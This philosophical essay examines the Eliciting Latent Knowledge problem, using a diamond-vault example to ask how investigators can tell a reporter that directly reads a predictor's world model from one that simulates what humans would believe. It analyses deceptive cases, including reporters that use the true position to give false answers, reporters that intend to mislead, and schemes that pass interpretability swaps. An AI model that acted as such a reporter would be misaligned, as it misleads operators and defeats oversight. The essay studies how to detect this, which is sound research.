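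A reporter that reasons for itself may be right when the predictor is wrong. If the predictor places the diamond at 2 when it is really at 1, a direct translator will repeat the mistake, while a reporter that reasons for itself might not. Failing the second reporter may seem harsh in this case, but the predictor may have learned from footage about attacks that no human understands, and a reporter trained only on questions that humans can answer had no comparable reason to learn about them.

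Suppose the reporter contains a full copy of the predictor and runs it on the same inputs. Swapping a state in the original doesn't change the answer, but swapping the same state in the copy changes it appropriately. This reporter directly reports what is in the copy. For someone who wants to protect a diamond, a report on the copy is as useful as a report on the original, so it seems reasonable to apply the three conditions to whichever model supplies the answer. The developers would then need separate evidence that this model is as good as the predictor, which they could get by having it forecast footage.

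Another way to detect reporters that bypass the predictor is to ask how many different predictors they would work with. Christiano and colleagues compare a translator to a dictionary. The translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would give nonsense answers if those variables stood for something else. A human simulator needs only the variables for the video, so it works with many more predictors, and a reporter that reads only the inputs would work with any. They considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, but a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers unless they match what it expects. These checks don't help the bad reporter with swaps, because when the investigator changes the position state, it gives either its old answer or nonsense, and neither fits the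 new state.

### Modelling what people mean by "diamond"

Even a direct translator has to model humans to some extent, because it must answer in their language. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* separates two things that a model of a human answering a question might contain. Let *s* be a possible course of events as the human's world model describes it, and let O(*s*) be what the human would observe if *s* happened. If the human observes ω, an idealised answer to question *q* is

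HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

The expression P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω) gives the probability of each course of events *s* once the human has seen ω. It contains the human's evidence and inference. The function Answer turns these probabilities into words, so it contains the vocabulary. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, its output might be that there was one until recently but it has probably left.

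A direct translator can use the same vocabulary with different probabilities. Let *m* be the predictor's state, and let T translate it into probabilities for courses of events that the human can describe. Then

DirectAnswer(*q*, *m*) = Answer(*q*, T(*m*)).

The third condition should allow a reporter to contain Answer and T, but not the human's inference from ω. Swapping the image alone, as before, should change only the simulator's answer. If people stopped using "diamond" for stones made in a laboratory, both reporters should change some of their answers. The meaning of the words is therefore an exception to the requirement that only the states for the things in question should affect the answer.

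In the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to map the humans' word for the object that moves diagonally to a certain pattern of five cells. To learn this mapping, a reporter might have to analyze how people infer the object from their counts of live cells, but it doesn't have to repeat that inference each time it answers.

The test is harder to apply when the human and the predictor divide up the world differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents only constantly changing physical fields, and a person who asks whether a chair is the same one they were sitting on a minute ago. They think the answer should ordinarily be "yes", because the person's explanation for why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 is that it is the same chair. That explanation would be wrong if someone had swapped in a lookalike in between, even by a method beyond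 human understanding. To translate "the same chair", the reporter has to model how humans explain things, but its answer still depends on why the chair looks the same, whatever the person noticed.

In another example, humans wrongly believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the predictor represents viruses. If a virus makes ten people ill after a party, and humans explain such clusters by miasma, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because the explanation corresponds to something real. But if someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should say there was no miasma, although a human might well infer it. A reporter can't translate "miasma" without modelling how humans use the word to reason about illness, so vocabulary and inference overlap here. The investigator can still distinguish the translator from the simulator by keeping the ten sick guests and changing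 the cause from a virus to poison, because only the translator's answer will change.

These cases suggest that a reporter may model how people use a word in general, so long as its answer doesn't depend on what a person would conclude from the evidence in a particular case. The rule fails for words that classify things by how they appear. The humans in the Game of Life example use "active" and "stable" as catch-all terms for patterns that confuse them. To decide whether a region is active, a translator may have to calculate the counts a human would see and whether they would fit a familiar object. The investigator could treat the question as one about appearances, so that the human's evidence is part of its subject, but would have to choose this reading before running the test, because the swaps can't show whether it is right.

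A predictor may also draw distinctions that the human's language lacks. For example, "jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. If a thief replaced a lump of one with the other, and a person from that time asked whether the jade was still in the vault, the reporter would answer "yes". It would satisfy all three conditions, but T would have mapped two of the predictor's states to one human description and lost a difference that might matter.

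Developers might hope to avoid studying human inference by describing a thing and having the reporter find what fits the description. Christiano and colleagues imagine telling a reporter attached to a physics model that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and is found in the Earth's mantle. A few such facts might single out diamonds, and developers could then check the result against everything else people know about them. But most of what people say about diamonds also fits "whatever a person would take to be a diamond", so the description has to exclude the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues are not sure that a simple enough description exists.

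### Correspondences that compose

The second-hand simulator is hard to exclude partly because a good model of an accurate belief is also a good model of what the belief is about. Let *f* map the predictor's belief states to the guard's possible beliefs, and let *g* map those beliefs to positions in the vault. If V, K and H are the matching relations among the states, the beliefs and the positions, then for any two belief states *a* and *b*,

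V(*a*, *b*) if and only if K(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)), if and only if H(*g*(*f*(*a*)), *g*(*f*(*b*))).

Applying *f* and then *g* therefore gives a structural correspondence between the belief states and the vault, so on Cummins's theory those states represent both the guard's beliefs and the vault. The loop makes the guard's current belief false, but it doesn't change the correspondence, because the guard's possible beliefs are still arranged like the positions.

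Ruling out all composite correspondences would rule out direct translation, which Christiano and colleagues describe as the composition of two mappings, one from the predictor's variables to reality and another from reality to the human's variables. They have no precise account of either mapping. *ELK Thought Dump* makes a similar point about belief in general with the example of a map, which needs a scale and a key to relate it to the territory.

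Shea's requirement that a correspondence play an unmediated role in explaining success handles this case better. The predictor uses its belief states to forecast whether the guard will run in. An investigator could explain the success of these forecasts by the match between the belief states and the diamond's position, but only by adding that the guard is usually right about the diamond. That explanation is mediated, so on Shea's theory the belief states represent the guard's beliefs. The position states help the predictor forecast what the camera will show when the loop ends, and their match with the diamond's position explains that success without any facts about anyone's beliefs.

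The test's result depends on whose success the investigator is explaining. The reporter succeeded in training by giving answers that humans accepted. The match between its answers and human beliefs explains this directly, while the match between its answers and the diamond explains it only because the humans were right. Requiring a match to explain the reporter's success in training would therefore count even a direct translator's answers as representing human beliefs. The investigator should instead apply this requirement to the predictor's states and the predictor's task. It will be less decisive if the predictor learned mainly from human writing, as in Williams's example of a language model that names capital cities, because people's beliefs then also help explain the predictor's success.

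A more elaborate composition can get past the swaps in the table. *ELK Proposal*, a 2022 forum post, suggests making an AI do part of its thinking inside a fixed simulation of a human. Partway through a forecast, an encoder writes the AI's current state into the simulated human's beliefs. The simulated human reasons for a while, and a decoder passes the results back so that the AI can finish the forecast. To answer questions, the system uses the encoder to write the AI's final state into the simulated human's beliefs, which a reporter then reads. The hope is that the AI will forecast best if the encoder translates faithfully.

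Evan Hubinger supplied a counterexample, which the post accepts. The encoder could compute what extra, imaginary cameras would show and give those videos to the simulated human. In training, the videos would show the situation accurately, so they might help the forecast about as much as a translation would. Outside training, the imaginary cameras could be fooled too.

In the looped-camera run, an imaginary camera elsewhere in the room would show the diamond at position 1. The reporter would answer 1, change its answer to 4 when the investigator changed the position state to 4, and ignore changes to the real image and the guard's belief, so it would match the direct translator in every row. But if the thief left a perfect fake, every imaginary camera would show a diamond, and the reporter would say the diamond was there even if the predictor had a variable for the fake. To detect this, the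 investigator has to keep the stone's appearance the same to every camera and change only whether it is genuine. The third condition must therefore cover evidence a human might be given as well as evidence a human actually sees.

### What the human's model lacks

Because a match with the vault is so easy to find, an investigator might learn more by looking for something that a model of the human leaves out. Suppose the guard has never heard of looped footage. In the guard's model, the diamond can be in any of five positions and the image always shows the true one, so there are five possible states. The vault also has five states when the loop is off. When the loop is on, the frozen image can show any of the five positions wherever the diamond is, which adds 25 states, for a total of 30.

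If the model of the guard has only five states, it can't correspond structurally to all 30 situations, whatever relations the investigator chooses, because it has too few states to cover them. It can mirror the positions alone, but not the positions, images and loop together. Newman's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because Newman accepted that we can learn from structure how many things there are.

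Counting states shows what a model could represent, but the investigator still needs swaps to find out whether the reporter uses those states. A predictor with all 30 states might contain the smaller model of the guard as one part, and a second-hand simulator would read only that part.

Real people know that someone can tamper with a camera. The human in Christiano and colleagues' probability example gave tampering a 1% chance, so a model of that human would contain a variable for it. The model would lack variables only for the methods of tampering that humans don't understand, and a human investigator would not know what variables to look for.

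The investigator could search for tampering without knowing the method used. They would change the predictor's states one at a time and note which changes alter the forecast of where the diamond will be when the loop ends but not the reporter's answer about the diamond. This search would miss methods of tampering whose effects never reach the camera. It would also pick up some innocent states, such as those that affect only what happens to the diamond after the moment the question is about.

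## Whether the test depends on training history

An investigator can look for structural similarity without knowing where a network came from, by measuring the relations among its states. But similarity alone matches those states with too many things. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, calls it an "extremely undemanding condition". Shea's fuller theory counts only matches that explain the system's success at a task, and that task depends partly on what training stabilised. Anyone who wants a purely internal test must therefore either accept too many matches or find a way to narrow them that, unlike Shea's, doesn't depend on the network's past.

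Suppose two laboratories each train a reporter from the same starting weights, on the same runs, in the same order. Labellers at one laboratory watch the footage, while those at the other check the pedestal in the vault. Nobody tampers with anything, so the labels agree and the two finished reporters are identical. Every swap has the same effect on both. Yet if training determines the task, the first reporter's task may be to report what a viewer of the footage would say, and the second's to report where the diamond is, so their states may stand for different things.

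Shea accepts that exact copies can differ in this way. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a machine like the one that moves along a bench to a power source. If a random jolt makes it head for a different spot, nothing yet makes this a failure at an old task rather than a success at a new one. Once the machine has recharged at the power source, that helps to explain why it is still running and still goes there, so from then on missing the source counts as failure. Shea thinks a system's present dispositions can't determine what counts as failure, because a system can be reliably wrong. For example, a guided missile that always misjudges its own location may land a kilometre north of its target every time.

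In their review of Shea's book, Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee note that Shea stays neutral on whether content has causal effects of its own. This might matter to a developer because the identical reporters will give the same answers in the same circumstances, so a difference in content that comes only from their histories can't make one safer to rely on.

### What the reporter's training stabilised

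For a reporter trained on human labels, the argument that its history matters has five premises:

1. A correspondence gives the reporter's states their content only if it explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the reporter performs its task.
2. The reporter's task is an outcome that its training stabilised.
3. Training rewarded the reporter for agreeing with human labels.
4. Throughout training, the labels agreed with the facts.
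5. In a tampered case, the label a human would give differs from the fact.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that every rewarded answer both matched the label and stated the fact, so the rewarded answers don't show whether training stabilised matching the label or stating the fact. The other premises imply that the content of the reporter's states depends on which of these training stabilised. Unless something else determines what the task was, examining the network won't show what those states stand for.

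Shea's evidential test favours the correspondence whose accuracy makes the most difference to success. On the training questions, correspondence with the diamond's position does equally well on this test as correspondence with the human's belief. Suppose there are 100 further runs with a looped camera, and in each the diamond is not where a person watching the footage would think it is. The reporter reads the predictor's position state, as a direct translator does. This state matches the diamond's position in 80 runs, the human's belief in 10, and neither in the last 10. An investigator can ask what would happen if the state matched the diamond's position in those last 10 runs, or if it matched the human's belief instead.

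| Position state in the last 10 runs | Successes if the task is to state the fact | Successes if the task is to match the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches neither | 80 | 10 |
| Matches the diamond | 90 | 10 |
| Matches the human's belief | 80 | 20 |

The test gives different results for the two tasks, although the network is the same in both columns. If the task is to state the fact, only a closer match between the state and the diamond's position improves performance, so the test implies that the state stands for that position. If the task is to match the label a fooled human would give, only a closer match with the human's belief improves performance. The test then implies that the state stands for where the human thinks the diamond is, and misrepresents it in 90 of the 100 runs.

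Even if the position state already stands for the diamond in the predictor's processing, it could have a different content for the reporter. Shea allows one state to have two contents when two systems use it for different purposes. For example, other fireflies use a female firefly's flashes to find a mate, while predators use them to find a meal. Similarly, the nervous system sends motor commands both to the muscles and to perceptual systems, which use them as information about what the body is doing.

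### Whether the label has the better claim

Training history may distinguish labels from facts even if the two always agreed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if all the small black things in a frog's history had been flies, natural selection could not determine whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or small black things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that when two properties always occur together, it can still be that only one of them has an effect. In the frog's case, it mattered that the catch was nutritious.

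Applied to the reporter, this reasoning seems to favour the label, because the diamond affected the weights only through what the labeller wrote.

Shea's account of learning supports this reading. When a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile. When people in an experiment learn which key to press by earning points, the points explain their behaviour, and why points motivate them is a separate question. By the same reasoning, the reporter's task could be to agree with the labeller, and why the labeller chose that label would be a separate question.

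This would have an odd result for the direct translator if its task was to match labels. It would respond to the diamond, yet its states would represent what a labeller believes. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a similar case, in which creatures called kimus like the red of the evening sun and climb hills towards it, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. Kimus can't detect snorfs. But if they are as simple as the other systems in Shea's case studies, the state that sends them uphill represents the direction that is free of snorfs, because this explains their survival.

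The preference for unmediated explanations also counts against treating the labeller's belief as the reporter's target, because the belief affected the weights only through what the labeller typed. If the rule is applied strictly, the reporter's task is to match entries in a file, and a reporter that worked out the labeller's belief perfectly would fail whenever the labeller pressed the wrong key. If that seems too close to the training machinery to be the task, "the diamond only mattered through the label" is a weaker objection than it first appeared.

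On Shea's theory, a task function is an outcome that a system reaches by many routes, which is a reason to look beyond the file. Labellers, camera angles and wordings vary, but the rewarded answers all put the diamond where the labeller believes it is, which in training is also where it actually is. The requirement of many routes therefore counts against the file entry but doesn't settle whether the task function concerns the labeller's belief or the fact. On balance, Shea's theory favours the label, but not decisively.

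### Feedback from people

Williams uses training history to decide what counts as success for a language model, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about human feedback. The example is again the model that still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital to Kraków with little publicity. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, adjusting it according to how far its prediction was from the actual token. This procedure does not take into account whether the likeliest continuation is true. Williams concludes that if a model has only this training, its task is to produce probable text, so "Warsaw" still counts as a success.

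Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. The reviewers may be asked to judge how helpful, honest and harmless each answer is. Williams argues that this stage selects against answers because they are false or incoherent. This can give a model the task of tracking the truth, which makes the answer "Warsaw" a failure.

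The distinction affects how researchers should score their experiments. Chen and colleagues studied language models' internal representations of where cities are. Williams objects that they scored the answers against real geography, even though the models had learned only to predict text.

But the reviewers might not have heard about Kraków. If the feedback stage took place after the move, they would reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków", and the network that imitates their preferences would learn to do the same. This kind of feedback selects for what reviewers believe, and for the truth only to the extent that their beliefs are accurate. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about learnable mistakes describes what happens when reviewers' beliefs differ from the truth during training.

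Part of Williams's claim still holds despite this objection. A reviewer who thinks Warsaw is the capital will accept "Warsaw", "It's Warsaw" or a full sentence saying so, and will reject an equally fluent sentence that names Gdańsk. The feedback therefore depends on what the answer means and what the reviewer believes about the world. Next-token training doesn't depend directly on either. Dependence on meaning is a real difference between the two stages, but the human simulator also gives answers whose meaning fits the labeller's view of the world.

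How closely feedback follows the truth depends on how reviewers form their beliefs. A reviewer who checks an official source before rating the answer would learn about Kraków. In the vault, labellers who inspect the pedestal would have given correct labels even if someone had looped the camera, while labellers who watch the footage would not. The two laboratories' files contain the same labels, so they don't show how the labels would have differed if the facts had changed but the footage had not.

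Developers chose easy cases so that people would label them correctly, and would have discarded any label they knew was wrong. The truth about the diamond therefore helps explain why those labels were in the training set, which gives some support to the reply that training stabilised the labels because they were true. The explanation is better for the laboratory that inspected the pedestal, since its labels would have been correct in more circumstances. For the laboratory that relied on footage, the truth explains the labels only as long as nobody tampers with the camera, and tampering is what the developers are worried about.

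### Purpose and present use

Developers could also appeal to what they built the reporter for. Shea counts deliberate design as a source of task functions, even for outcomes that no feedback could stabilise. For example, an engineer could design a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. The developers meant the reporter to state facts, so stating facts could be its task by design.

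Design can conflict with other sources of function, however. Someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark, which would give it a function that evolution didn't. Similarly, a reporter could have the task of stating facts because of its design and the task of matching labels because of its training, and its states could have a different content relative to each task. For an outcome to count as a system's task, Shea also requires the system to produce it robustly. A human simulator states the facts in many ordinary cases but not when the camera shows a loop, while a direct translator states them even then. One could therefore say that only the translator has the task of stating facts, but an investigator would first need to know how each reporter answers in tampered cases, which is what the developers were hoping to find out.

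Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, gives an account of function that doesn't depend on a history of selection. Organisms have goals in a minimal sense, such as survival and reproduction, because a population whose members never achieve them dies out. The function of a trait, or of an artefact that organisms build and use, is its stable contribution to these goals. Sentient and intelligent organisms can also have other goals, which give rise to functions in the same way. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* groups Piccinini with Jonny Lee among philosophers who argue that realists can treat content as causally relevant to a system. Lee's *Rise of the swamp creatures* (2021) discusses a mechanistic approach to content.

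On an account like this, the two identical reporters would have the same function if the same people used them to guard the same diamond. True answers help those people and a false "yes" lets a thief escape, so success would mean giving the correct answer about whether the diamond is there. Shea's evidential test would then favour interpreting the answers as being about the diamond, whatever the labellers had been looking at.

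The account doesn't make the test internal, because it replaces facts about past training with facts about the users' goals. Shea also objects more generally that if functions depended on what would be beneficial, there would be too many of them, since almost any effect would benefit a system in some circumstances. If a company uses the same reporter to reassure customers whose valuables it stores, a comforting "yes" may contribute to the company's goals more steadily than the truth does.

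The account also doesn't distinguish the two kinds of reporter, simulators and translators. Piccinini allows an artefact to have a function that it can't perform, as long as others of its type can. If both belong to the type "reporter", both have the function of stating facts, and the simulator performs it badly. This explains what is wrong with the simulator, but developers would still have to find out whether they had a simulator or a translator.

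### Taking the contents from the predictor

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the reporter's task out of the test and basing the contents of the states on the predictor's training. In the table, only the column for stating the fact matches the position state's content for the predictor. The swaps don't depend on why anyone trained the reporter.

On this approach, a reporter could pass as a direct translator even though its task was to match labels. This need not trouble developers. Someone looking for the evening sun could follow a kimu, whatever the kimu's internal states represent. Similarly, a reporter whose answers follow the predictor's position state gives the operator information about the diamond, even if, on some theory of content, the reporter represents a labeller's opinion.

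The predictor's training history still matters, and it raises the same question. Training compares the predictor's forecasts with later footage, so the diamond affects the predictor's weights only through the camera, just as it affected the reporter's weights only through a label. If the most direct influence on training determined what every state represents, all of the predictor's states would represent images.

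But a system's overall task doesn't determine the content of every step. Williams imagines a language model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a representation of the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth to predict what such a person would write. One of its internal states could then stand for a fact about the world, even though its task is to produce probable text. Another model might produce the same text by relying only on which words tend to occur together, so the task alone doesn't show which method a model uses.

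Similarly, a predictor could forecast footage by working out where the diamond is and then what the camera will show. This gives the predictor's position state a better claim to stand for the diamond than the reporter's final answer has, because the state is a step in a longer calculation and the diamond's position can explain why that step is useful. The reporter's answer is the output that training scored, so there is no later step whose usefulness the diamond's position could explain.

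A narrow training history could still leave the position state's content unsettled. If the predictor only ever forecasts one camera's images, the state might stand for the diamond's position or for what that camera will show when the loop ends. Shea accepts that simple systems have somewhat indeterminate contents, and argues that use in a wider range of situations makes them more determinate. For example, people and other animals have a system for estimating which of two collections has more items. Its states also vary with the items' total surface area, but the number of items explains the system's success across many kinds of collection, so Shea takes the states to represent number.

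A predictor that learned from cameras, scales and alarms in many buildings would give an investigator the same kind of reason to think that its position state represents the diamond. No single camera's images would explain why that state helped to forecast both the weight on a pedestal and the view of it. The training data would have to include cases in which some sensors are wrong and others are right, because sensors that always agree would support the alternatives equally. Even varied data would leave out anything that no sensor registered, such as the difference between the diamond and a fake with the same appearance and weight.

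## Whether a direct report is an honest one

An answer can have any of four properties without the others. It can be true, it can match what the system believes, and the system can give it without intending to mislead anyone. It can also be direct, meaning that the reporter reads it from the world-model variable for the fact in question. So an investigator who shows that the predictor's position state stands for the diamond's position, and that the reporter's answer follows it, has not yet shown that the reporter is honest.

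### True answers and best guesses

Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness by the environment as it really is, and honesty by the agent's own model of that environment. For a question about a variable Y, the answer *y* is truthful if and only if Y = *y*. It is honest if and only if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

Pᴬ(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = *ŷ* | *o*),

where Pᴬ is probability in the agent's own model and *o* is everything the agent observes when it answers. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent counts as truthful or honest only if all its answers are, in every distribution.

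A predictor's best guess can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose a predictor gives positions 0 to 4 in the vault probabilities of 30%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 25%. If an honest answer is the predictor's best guess, the honest answer to "How far is the diamond from the door?" is 0, although the predictor gives that answer a 70% chance of being wrong. If the question asked for the expected value, the honest answer would be 2.05. If it asked whether the system believes the diamond is at any particular position, the honest answer might be "no". Friedl and colleagues accept that each of these readings needs its own definition. They chose the best guess partly because current language models assert facts in ordinary sentences, but an operator who hears "the diamond is at 0" may become much more than 30% confident that it is there.

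An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or because the speaker has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a report of offside that happens to be wrong. Nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but thinks someone has bribed them and so disallows a good goal.

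Theorem 4.1 sets conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. The agent's observations must always determine Y, meaning that, given those observations, one value has probability 1 in the real environment. The agent must also be capable enough. Richens and Everitt proved that the probabilities in an agent's model get closer to the real ones as its expected score approaches that of the best possible policy. Once the error in these probabilities is below one half, the agent gives the true value of Y a probability above 50%, so the true value is its best guess and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The result holds for almost all environments of the restricted kind that Theorem 5.1 covers, as long as no single policy is best regardless of the probabilities.

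The condition on observations is demanding. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet it, no matter how capable the referee is, and neither does a vault where a thief might leave a fake that no sensor can detect. The theorem doesn't imply that capable agents are honest. An evaluation simulator can be well past the threshold, so that its best guess is always true, and still give an answer that differs from that guess.

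### Four cases

The table compares four reporters. In the first three rows, the system's belief is whatever the predictor's position state stands for.

| Reporter | True | Matches the belief | Direct | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the position and inverts it | No | No | Reads the right variable | Possible |
| Repeats the predictor's mistake | No | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Simulates a human who is right by luck | Yes | Yes | No | None needed |
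| Sincerely defers to a human who is wrong | No | Depends on what counts as belief | No | None |

In the looped-camera run, the diamond is at position 1 and the camera shows it at 3. A reporter that subtracts the position from 4 answers 3, as the human simulator does. If the investigator changes the position state to 4, this inverter answers 0, while the simulator still answers 3 and a direct translator answers 4. The inverter depends entirely on the right variable, so reading the right variable is not enough to make a reporter honest. The exact test rejects the inverter only because the test requires the answer to fit the state as the questioner would understand it.

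Training would eliminate a reporter that always inverts the truth, because it would get the easy questions wrong, but not one that inverts it only when the diamond and the camera disagree. Asked whether the diamond is there, this second reporter always gives the camera's answer, because the camera shows the opposite of the truth whenever the two disagree. Swapping the two variables and checking the final answer therefore can't distinguish it from a human simulator. Both fail the test, but only the inverting reporter uses the truth to choose its false answer. An investigator would have to examine the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

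An inverter need not intend to deceive anyone, since a single weight with the wrong sign could produce one. Its answers are still dishonest under Friedl and colleagues' definition, which compares the answer with the belief and ignores intent. An investigator could look for intent by changing what the listener will do with the answer. If the operator announces that they will invert every answer they receive, a reporter that is trying to mislead has a reason to give the real position, while a faulty one will go on inverting. The misleading reporter's answer would then be true and direct and match the system's belief, even though it was given in order to deceive. A reporter that passes the full test may therefore still be insincere.

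The second row of the table corresponds to the case of the referee with fallible linesmen. A direct translator repeats the predictor's mistakes, so its reports can be false, but here they are still honest provided that the position state holds the system's best guess. Honesty is harder to judge if the reporter computes the correct position itself. If the predictor and reporter count as one system, that system has two conflicting representations of the vault. Friedl and colleagues give each agent a single model, so their definition doesn't settle which answer is honest.

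Suppose the thief loops the footage but then panics and leaves the diamond at position 3. The lucky simulator answers 3, which is true and is also the predictor's best guess, so an answer can be true and honest without being direct. The simulator is still not an honest agent, because its answers would stop matching the predictor's best guess if the theft succeeded. But a simulator of an evaluator who never erred would match it everywhere, since, as Friedl and colleagues note, the best guess about an infallible evaluator's verdict is always the best guess about the fact. Even an agent that is honest in every environment could therefore fail the test, because the test changes the agent's internal states and their definition of an honest agent varies only the environment.

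A system might also defer to people because its model represents them as better judges. Suppose its other evidence favours position 1 over position 3 by 9 to 1, it expects a person to say 3, and it takes people to be right 99% of the time when choosing between the two. If it treats the person's verdict as independent evidence, the odds of position 1 against position 3 become 9 × 1 to 1 × 99, so position 3 has a 92% probability. Answering 3 is then honest, but false and not direct. If the system took people to be right only 80% of the time, it would still favour position 1, at 69%.

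The verdict comes from looped footage that the system has already taken into account, so it isn't really independent evidence. But training would not have corrected the system's trust in the labellers if they were right throughout it. A report can therefore be sincere without being direct. Sincerity is still not enough for the developers, who wanted the information that points to position 1.

It is also unclear whether this system believes the diamond is at 3. Its position state may still be 1, and it may still use that state to forecast what the camera will show when the loop ends. If the position state is the belief, the answer is dishonest.

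### When a variable counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a language model's internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them must be true. But as in the problem of the two reporters, investigators can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

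Coherence means that the states fit together logically and in their probabilities. A model that strongly believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also strongly believe "the dog is to the left of the cup". The requirement applies even where nobody knows the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way has to be odd or even. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other structures are coherent too. For any complete possible world *w*, the property of being true at *w* obeys all the rules for "and", "or" and "not", even if nobody thinks *w* is actual. They give "believed by most Westerners" as another example, but that property can violate the rule for "and", because if 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. A single careful observer's conclusions don't have this flaw, so coherence would not expose a good human simulator.

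Uniformity means that one method of reading off beliefs works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because it makes the state useful to investigators. They allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of truth.

Use means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. For example, a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain might recommend a newspaper instead if an investigator altered its representation of whether umbrellas keep people dry. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a deceiver also does better with true beliefs, as the inverting reporter shows. When the diamond is at 1, the reporter answers 3. If an investigator changes its position state to 3, it answers 1, so its false belief makes it tell the truth. The lie depends on the position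 state, which is part of why that state is a belief in this system.

Language models meet some of these standards approximately. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities measured in controlled factual domains were rarely exactly coherent, but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change coherently over time. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models more closely follow Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

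*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' measured beliefs with their decisions in screening for kidney disease, playing the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasting the results of experiments. In these settings, treating highly capable models as having beliefs helped predict what they did, and the probabilities they stated measured those beliefs relatively well. An inverting liar that acted on its real beliefs would make decisions that didn't match its statements, but a reporter that only answers questions makes no other decisions to compare with its answers.

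In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. During a trial, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptances also vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activity, can detect this difference. They want investigators to study behaviour across many contexts instead.

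Their distinction matters for honesty because a reporter that reads an acceptance, which is only a working assumption, will state it as a fact. Investigators can also look for the distinction inside a network. They could keep the footage the same, make the consequences of a wrong answer worse, and see whether the position state changes.

Relying on behaviour alone would make the problem worse. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers a model's beliefs from the answers it consistently gives when asked directly. By that measure, a reporter that inverts every answer would count as believing its false answers, so it could not count as dishonest.

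### Representing something and holding it true

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a marker by which a model tags sentences as true. A position state is more like a mark on a map. Chalmers's category of generalised propositional attitudes allows for such states. An ordinary propositional attitude, such as a belief or a desire, combines a content with a stance towards it. Chalmers's wider category also includes a mouse's map-like representation of places, which the mouse can be seen as endorsing, and the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Using this category avoids the question of whether a predictor has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that full-blown belief requires dispositions to act, and a predictor that only makes forecasts may have none. This is less of a worry if the predictor's states only need to be generalised propositional attitudes.

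The separation of content from stance matters more for the two reporters. "The diamond is gone" could be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition, and a structural correspondence doesn't show which. The vault's predictor uses suppositions whenever it forecasts the results of a plan. If it runs a thousand plans and the diamond disappears in three hundred of them, it believes, for each of those three hundred, that the diamond will be gone if the vault carries out the plan. It doesn't believe that the diamond is gone, although the same internal state may stand for the missing diamond each time, with the same relations to the other states. A reporter that read this state and answered "the diamond is gone" would have read the right variable but stated something the system doesn't believe.

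An investigator can tell the two roles apart by how far the effects of a change spread. Altering the diamond's position within the run for one plan should not change the forecasts for other plans, while altering the state that represents the diamond's current position should affect the forecast for every plan that starts from that state.

The predictor similarly keeps another person's beliefs separate from its own representation of the world. When it represents the guard as believing that the diamond is at 3, it represents a fact about the guard, which affects its forecast of what the guard will do but not its estimate of where the diamond is. A second-hand simulator drops "the guard believes that" and keeps "the diamond is at 3".

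Chalmers wants investigators to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes and their contents. For the looped-camera run, it might record a judgement that the diamond is at 1, a judgement that the guard thinks it is at 3, and a supposition about what would happen if the alarm rang. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) replies that there may be no unique log to recover. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may fit equally well. For example, a system that answers 3 might believe the diamond is at 1 but want to agree with people, or it might trust people and believe the diamond is at 3.

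Swaps can rule out some of these interpretations. Suppose a swap changes how reliable the system takes people to be. If its forecasts of where the diamond will turn up also change, its trust in people is shaping its view of the vault. If only its answers change, the trust may be no more than a policy for talking to people. Some systems may fall in between, with forecasts that follow one position for the diamond and answers that sincerely follow another. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict shifts with the prompt may have no stable belief, as people sometimes half-believe things. The same could be true of a system whose forecasts and answers disagree, and an operator who asks where the diamond is would need to hear about both positions.

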